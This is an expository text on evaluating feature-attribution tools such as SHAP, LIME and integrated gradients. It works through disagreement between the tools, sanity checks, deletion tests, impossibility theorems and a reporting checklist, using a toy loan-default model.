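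These scores should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. Compas has seven features, and two random lists of five of them share 71% of their entries on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 would be no better than chance. Two random rankings put the same feature in a given position one time in seven on Compas and one time in 20 on German Credit. This difference accounts for part of the stronger disagreement on German Credit, as Krishna and colleagues also suspected.

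Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. For the model 10·x1 + 6·x2 and an applicant at (0.5, 2), the gradient is 10 for x1 and 6 for x2, while the gradient times the input is 5 and 12. The rankings are opposite, but both are exact, because the gradient is the effect per unit and the gradient times the input is the total effect compared with an average applicant.

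Sarpong and Commey suggest ruling out such mismatches first. This means checking that both tools explain the same output and use the same features, then that they fill in hidden features the same way and share a baseline, and finally rerunning each tool with a larger sample. Only disagreement that remains after these steps counts as real.

Practitioners seem to resolve disagreements less carefully. In an online study, Krishna's team showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations for the Compas network and asked which they would rely on. They picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements involving it, and gradient times input in 7% of those involving that method. A third of their reasons were about the tool's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about which explanation fitted their intuition, though a false explanation can also seem plausible.

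The paper's most quoted figure is that 86% either used arbitrary rules or didn't know how to resolve disagreements, but it comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal rules for picking a tool, five had no method, and two tried to measure how well each explanation matched the model.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Tools that query the model on the same kind of invented rows can be wrong in the same way. The earlier model g predicts x1 but adds 5 when the two features differ by more than 1, which happens for only 0.16% of real applicants. For an applicant with both features at 0.3, a fair account of how g treats real applicants credits x1 with 0.3 and x2 with nothing.

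| Tool | Loan amount | Monthly repayment |
|---|---|---|
| LIME with default bins | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| SHAP, drawing every feature separately | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| SHAP, copying hidden features from real applicants | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The two tools that agree are both wrong about real applicants. They agree because both sample loan amount and repayment independently, which makes gaps larger than 1 common in their samples. A majority vote among the three would reject the third tool's correct answer. The close match between LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs is also weak evidence, because both blank out the same segments of the picture and fit a linear model to the results.

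Developers can also train a model so that explanation tools agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement as a quantity to control during training. This might lead to a simpler model that is easier to explain. But if the bank has trained its model until LIME and SHAP agree, their agreement is no longer a test of either tool. Chaszczewicz cites a more general objection by Neely and colleagues, that scoring one tool by its agreement with another assumes the other is nearly right.

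### Planting a known reason

A better test adds a known effect to the training data. The bank could add a column with a random branch code of 0 or 1, add 15 days to the recorded delay of every borrower with code 1, and retrain the model. It should then switch the code in some rows and confirm that the predictions change by about 15 days. Finally, it should run the explanation tool and check whether the tool gives the code the right amount of credit. If the bank skipped the switching step, low credit could mean either that the tool missed the code or that the model never learned it.

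Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text by Bastings and colleagues, who insert known shortcut words into the training data, verify that the classifier relies on them and check whether the tool ranks them near the top. They value this test because it shows what the model relies on, whereas words that people marked as important show only what people rely on.

This test is flawed because a planted reason is usually simpler than the real ones. The branch code is independent of everything else, so conditional SHAP credits it correctly and passes, but the method still gives monthly repayment 9.5 of the declined applicant's 20 days. Chaszczewicz likewise warns that success on data with known reasons may not carry over to the dataset of interest. The planted feature should therefore resemble the features being tested. To test how a tool handles correlated features, the bank would have to plant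 a correlated pair and give only one of them an effect.

### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran the random-label experiment on handwritten digits described earlier and added a test that needs no retraining. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones and explained the same picture again. They did this one layer at a time, and also cumulatively from the output layer down until all the weights were random. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend on what the network learned.

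Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its pictures stayed the same however much of the network the team randomised. The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the team randomised many layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their credit stayed similar. But the signs of the credit changed, so the rank correlation with signs included fell to about zero almost immediately.

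A calculation shows how the outline can survive. Suppose 80% of a picture's pixels are black, with the value 0, and the tool multiplies the gradient by the input. Those pixels get a credit of 0 from any network. If signs are ignored, the credits from two networks with unrelated weights then have a rank correlation of at least 0.98, even if the order of the remaining pixels is random. Adebayo's team also found that an edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures much like those from some explanation tools. They concluded that looking at the pictures is a poor way to judge whether an explanation depends on the model.

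Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised an image model layer by layer, found that the explanation pictures changed a lot, and took this as a sign that the pictures highlight what the model uses. Passing the test doesn't show that. A tool that swapped the labels of the bank's two features would attribute 20 days to the repayment and 0 to the loan amount. It would be wrong every time, but it would still pass because its output would change with the model's weights.

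A tool that fails the check on one task may still be sensitive to the weights on others. Chaszczewicz cites work by Yona and Greenfeld which found that the check's result depends on the combination of tool, network and task.

The test is less useful for tabular tools. SHAP and LIME compute their results from the model's outputs, so those results will almost always change when the outputs do, and passing the test tells us little. Sarpong and Commey's table of published results has no entry for either tool. Decision trees don't have layers of weights, so a tester would have to shuffle the values in the leaves or retrain on shuffled labels.

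### Deleting the top features

Deletion tests check a feature ranking against the model's behaviour. You replace the top-ranked feature with a neutral value, such as its average, record the model's score, then replace the second feature too, and so on. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a neutral input and adds the features back in ranked order, so a faithful ranking should make the score rise quickly. Both tests are popular because they don't require a known correct explanation.

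But deletion creates the unrealistic inputs that cause extrapolation. Suppose a model predicts x1, the loan amount, but subtracts 5 whenever x1 exceeds x2, the repayment, by more than 1, which affects 0.08% of real applicants. For the declined applicant at (2, 2), it predicts 2. Setting the loan amount to the average of 0 lowers the prediction to 0. Setting the repayment to 0 instead lowers it to −3, because the applicant now has a large loan with an average repayment. The test therefore gives a better score to an explanation that ranks repayment first, although repayment makes no difference for almost all real applicants.

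Deletion can also miss important features when either one is enough to produce the prediction. Suppose a bank declines anyone with either of two features above 1. For an applicant at (2, 2), deleting one feature leaves the decision unchanged, so deleting them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. Chaszczewicz reports the same objection from research on graphs, where a class may depend on either of two patterns and removing one has no effect if the other remains.

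ROAR (remove and retrain) avoids unrealistic inputs by retraining after each deletion. It blanks out the top-ranked features in every row, trains a new model and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions. If the ranking is good, deleting its top features should lower accuracy more than random deletions do. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests, though a computationally demanding one, since every point on the curve needs a new model.

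However, ROAR tests the retrained model, not the one in use. Removing loan amount lowers the bank's error, as shown earlier, while removing repayment leaves it at about 110. An explanation that wrongly named repayment would therefore score better on ROAR than the one that correctly named loan amount.

Different tests can also rank the same tools in opposite orders. Sarpong and Commey cite research by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular measures of faithfulness correlate only weakly with each other. They recommend using several measures and reporting where they conflict.

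### Different models with the same attribution

Even when SHAP values are computed perfectly, two models can have the same values for an applicant and respond in opposite ways to a change in the loan amount. All three formulas below predict 40 days for the declined applicant and 20 days on average, and none of them uses monthly repayment.

| Formula for predicted days late | SHAP credit for loan amount | Change in days per unit of loan amount, near 2 |
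|---|---|---|
| 20 + 10·x1 | 20 | +10 |
| 24 + 16·x1 − 4·x1² | 20 | 0 |
| 28 + 22·x1 − 8·x1² | 20 | −10 |

A slightly smaller loan would help the applicant under the first formula, make no difference under the second and hurt them under the third. Someone who sees only "loan amount, 20 days" can't tell which formula applies.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness, another name for local accuracy, means that the credits add up to the gap from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function.

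Suppose a user wants to distinguish two behaviours near an input, such as rising and falling with the loan amount, and applies some rule to the attribution. Let specificity be the rule's chance of recognising the first behaviour, for the model where it does worst, and sensitivity its worst-case chance of recognising the second. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both measures, and a rule that always answers "rising" scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. No rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee a better combination.

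The proof assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, which is true whenever the baseline is the training data and the neighbourhood is small. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave as specified near the input and follow almost any line elsewhere. This freedom makes it possible to adjust the average prediction until the credits match. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't.

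### How far does the theorem reach?

The result is about the worst case, so it doesn't prove that attributions usually mislead. A bank would probably notice that the third formula in the table predicts −48 days for a loan amount of −2. But Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction for more than a quarter of the curves in a simple one-feature family with randomly chosen coefficients.

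They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the prediction changed. They then tested how well attributions could be used to tell whether raising the feature would raise the prediction and whether the prediction was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no tool did well on images.

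The results on direction partly reflect how SHAP defines its values. SHAP multiplies a feature's effect by the distance of the feature's value from the mean, so even for the bank's linear formula the sign gives the right direction for only half of all borrowers. The experiment is still a fair test of common practice, since people do read the sign this way. The good results for LIME may not hold under its default settings, which don't draw rows around the input as Bilodeau's team did.

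The theorem concerns different models with the same attribution, so it does not prove that disagreement between tools is unavoidable, though Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof. It also does not make the SHAP values wrong, since the applicant's loan amount accounts for the full 20 days above average in all three formulas. The theorem limits what else one may infer from that number.

The remedy is to query the model directly. At loan amounts of 1.9 and 2.1, the first formula gives 39 and 41 days, the second gives 39.96 both times, and the third gives 40.92 and 38.92. These two extra queries show whether each formula's output rises, stays the same or falls, which no attribution could show. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries reliably detect whether a model responds to a feature, provided there is a limit to how steeply its output can change. The number of queries needed grows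 exponentially with the number of features that move together. In their example with ten pixels, it takes about 20,000 queries to detect a response more than 90% of the time.

### When an explanation carries information

An auditor often can't query the model and sees only a prediction and its explanation. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the model could be a decision tree of any size, one SHAP explanation or one imperfect anchor doesn't help the auditor rule out any pattern of predictions on other applicants.

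The exact definition starts with a class of models F that the auditor considers possible. F_predict contains the models in F that give the observed prediction for the applicant. F_explain contains those that also fit the explanation. The explanation is informative if F_explain is less complex than F_predict, where the measure is Rademacher complexity:

R_n(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ·f(xᵢ) ]

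To compute the complexity of a model class F, we draw n random inputs xᵢ, give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by coin toss, and find the model in F whose scores best match the labels. The complexity is the average match over many such draws. If scores lie between −1 and 1, a class that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1. A single fixed model has a complexity of 0, since it is chosen before the coin tosses and its matches average out to 0.

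For trees of unlimited depth, the complexity is 1 both before and after the SHAP explanation. Interventional SHAP values depend on the overall average prediction and on predictions for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, n randomly drawn inputs share no values with the applicant. A deep tree can give each of these inputs its own tiny leaf with any score, and the rest of the tree can be adjusted to keep the average the same. So the SHAP values don't exclude any labelling of the n inputs.

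The argument for imperfect anchors is similar. A rule with 95% precision allows some exceptions, and n tiny leaves use almost none of that allowance, so all n inputs could be exceptions. A perfect anchor allows no exceptions, so every input that satisfies the rule must have the same label, which reduces the complexity for trees of any depth. But the reduction can be small. The complexity falls from 1 to 0.95 with 10% coverage, and to 0.995 with 1% coverage.

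Limiting the depth of the tree makes SHAP and imperfect anchors informative again. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves. Once all of them are used to fit the random labels, none are left to adjust the tree's average prediction. The SHAP credits sum to the prediction minus that average, so the average can be calculated from them, and this rules out some trees.

### Limits of the definition, and the EU AI Act

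Unrestricted trees are an extreme assumption, since a tree trained on 10,000 rows can't have more than 10,000 leaves. But limiting the number of leaves may not help much if the limit is large. Günther and colleagues' proof for SHAP uses at least as many random inputs as the tree can have leaves, and a tree of depth 20 can have over a million. Their definition only separates informative explanations from uninformative ones, and they leave measuring how informative an explanation is to future work.

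They conclude that one can't deduce any tangible information from current explanations unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's local stability. Their theorems don't support a conclusion this strong. The auditor can deduce from a prediction of 40 days and credits of 20 and 0 that the average prediction is 20, whatever the size of the tree. If an anchor's true precision on real applicants is 95%, someone who uses it to predict the decision for a randomly chosen applicant it covers will be right 95% of the time. The definition doesn't count either deduction as information, because it depends on whether any labelling of the sample remains possible, not on how likely that labelling is.

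The theorems matter more when an applicant or regulator wants to contest a decision. Neither can use one explanation to show that the bank treated a particular similar applicant inconsistently, because the model could do almost anything for that applicant and still match the explanation. Having several explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any number of them.

Günther and colleagues apply this to Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which they cite as an example of a legal right to an explanation. They "find it hard to imagine" that current tools of this kind could be appropriate under the Act. This is the judgement of computer scientists, who acknowledge that the interpretation of such laws is still debated. A theorem about complexity gives regulators a reason to ask for more than a list of feature attributions, but it can't settle what a law requires.

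The developer could, for instance, disclose a limit on how sharply the model's output can change, or guarantee that the explanation stays nearly the same for all inputs within a stated distance. The bank could give the declined applicant the rule "loan amount above 1, decline" and a proof that it has no exceptions. A logical solver can produce such a proof for many tree models, as with the anchors tested earlier.

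### Why people skip the checks

Few of these checks are difficult, but nothing in a finished chart shows that they are needed. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use the SHAP package and InterpretML, a library whose models consist of one readable curve per feature. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched 11 others use the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197 more. In a summary of the paper, Jude (2020) reports that the participants tended to trust the tools too much. Krishna and colleagues cite the study as evidence that data scientists don't understand the tools well and can't use them effectively to debug models.

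This is a problem for any advice that relies on users noticing when something looks wrong. It is safer to decide which checks to run, and which results would rule out an explanation, before seeing the chart.

### An order for the checks

The checks below start with those that need the least effort, and their order avoids wasted work. Confirming that an explanation is stable is of little use if it addresses the wrong question. The numerical limits are suggestions, and a bank should set its own according to how much harm a wrong explanation could do.

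1. Write down the question, including the output to explain and the comparison group. "Why did the model predict 40 days when the average is 20?" suits interventional SHAP. Stop if the question is what makes borrowers late, because these tools describe the model. If the question is what a smaller loan would do to the decision, query the model instead.
2. Check the data's correlations by predicting each feature from all the others. Stop reporting separate credits if the interventional and conditional versions name different top features and the question doesn't settle which version to use. Report one credit for the group instead.
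3. Test whether the tool's invented rows are realistic, using a classifier that tries to tell them from real ones. If it succeeds easily, compare the predictions of several retrained models on the invented rows. Stop if they disagree there by more than the effect that the explanation reports.
4. Repeat the run about 20 times with different random seeds. If the main reason changes in more than one run, increase the sample. Stop naming a single main reason if it still changes, and report a tie.
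5. Vary the settings that the question leaves open, such as the kernel width, the intervals or the exact comparison sample. Stop if the top feature or its sign depends on a choice that nobody can justify. If the explanation is meant to hold for more than the current version of the model, retrain the model as well.
6. Test the explanation on held-out rows. For an anchor, stop if its precision there is below the figure the bank intends to report, or no better than the precision of a rule without conditions. For LIME, stop if the surrogate predicts the model's output for similar real applicants no better than a constant would. For SHAP, replace the top feature, or its whole group, with values from real applicants in the comparison group, and stop if the prediction barely moves.
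7. Report the assumptions. Stop if an essential one is unknown, such as which baseline the software used.

The declined applicant's explanation passes the first check for the question about the model. The second check raises a warning because the correlation is 0.95, but the interventional version is still the right one for that question. In the third check, a classifier can detect the invented rows with about 81% accuracy, which does no harm if retraining always gives nearly the same formula. But if retraining sometimes gives 20 + 10·x2, the models disagree widely on those rows, and the bank should report 20 days for the two features together.

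The tests with planted reasons and randomised weights come first. They evaluate a tool, so a bank can run them once when it adopts the tool and again when it changes the type of model.

### The reporting checklist

For the last step, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist, which they do not present as an agreed standard. The right-hand column shows the checklist completed for the declined applicant, assuming that the bank's formula is stable under retraining.

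| Item | Entry for the declined applicant |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | 20 + 10·x1, predicted days late |
| 2. Features and display | Loan amount and monthly repayment, both standardised; signed credits in days |
| 3. Baseline | All applicants, with an average prediction of 20 |
| 4. How the tool fills in hidden features | Interventional |
| 5. Path or sampling method | Both possible orders of the two features |
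| 6. Guaranteed properties | Credits sum to the gap of 20 days; a feature that the formula ignores gets 0 |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | None, as the calculation is exact |
| 8. Randomisation test | Replacing the weights 10 and 0 with 3 and −4 changes the credits from 20 and 0 to 6 and −8 |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Setting the loan amount to the average lowers the prediction by 20 days; raising it by 0.01 raises its credit by 0.1 |
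| 10. Known failures that apply | The features have a correlation of 0.95, and the credits don't show what makes borrowers late |

The ninth item on the checklist needs care, because infidelity, a standard measure, can give a correct explanation a bad score. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in prediction that an attribution implies for a small perturbation and the actual change. It treats each credit as an effect per unit. For the bank's formula and perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.1, LIME's weight of 10 has an infidelity of 0, while SHAP's equally correct credit of 20 has an infidelity of 1. Sarpong and Commey's own example, TreeSHAP on a credit model with 14 features, reports an infidelity of 0.012 but no measure of stability, although the checklist includes one.

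The list omits two useful entries. One is the decision the explanation is meant to inform, which a reader needs to judge whether the baseline in item 3 was appropriate. The other is how often the main reason stays the same when the model is retrained, since item 7 covers only the randomness of the explanation tool.
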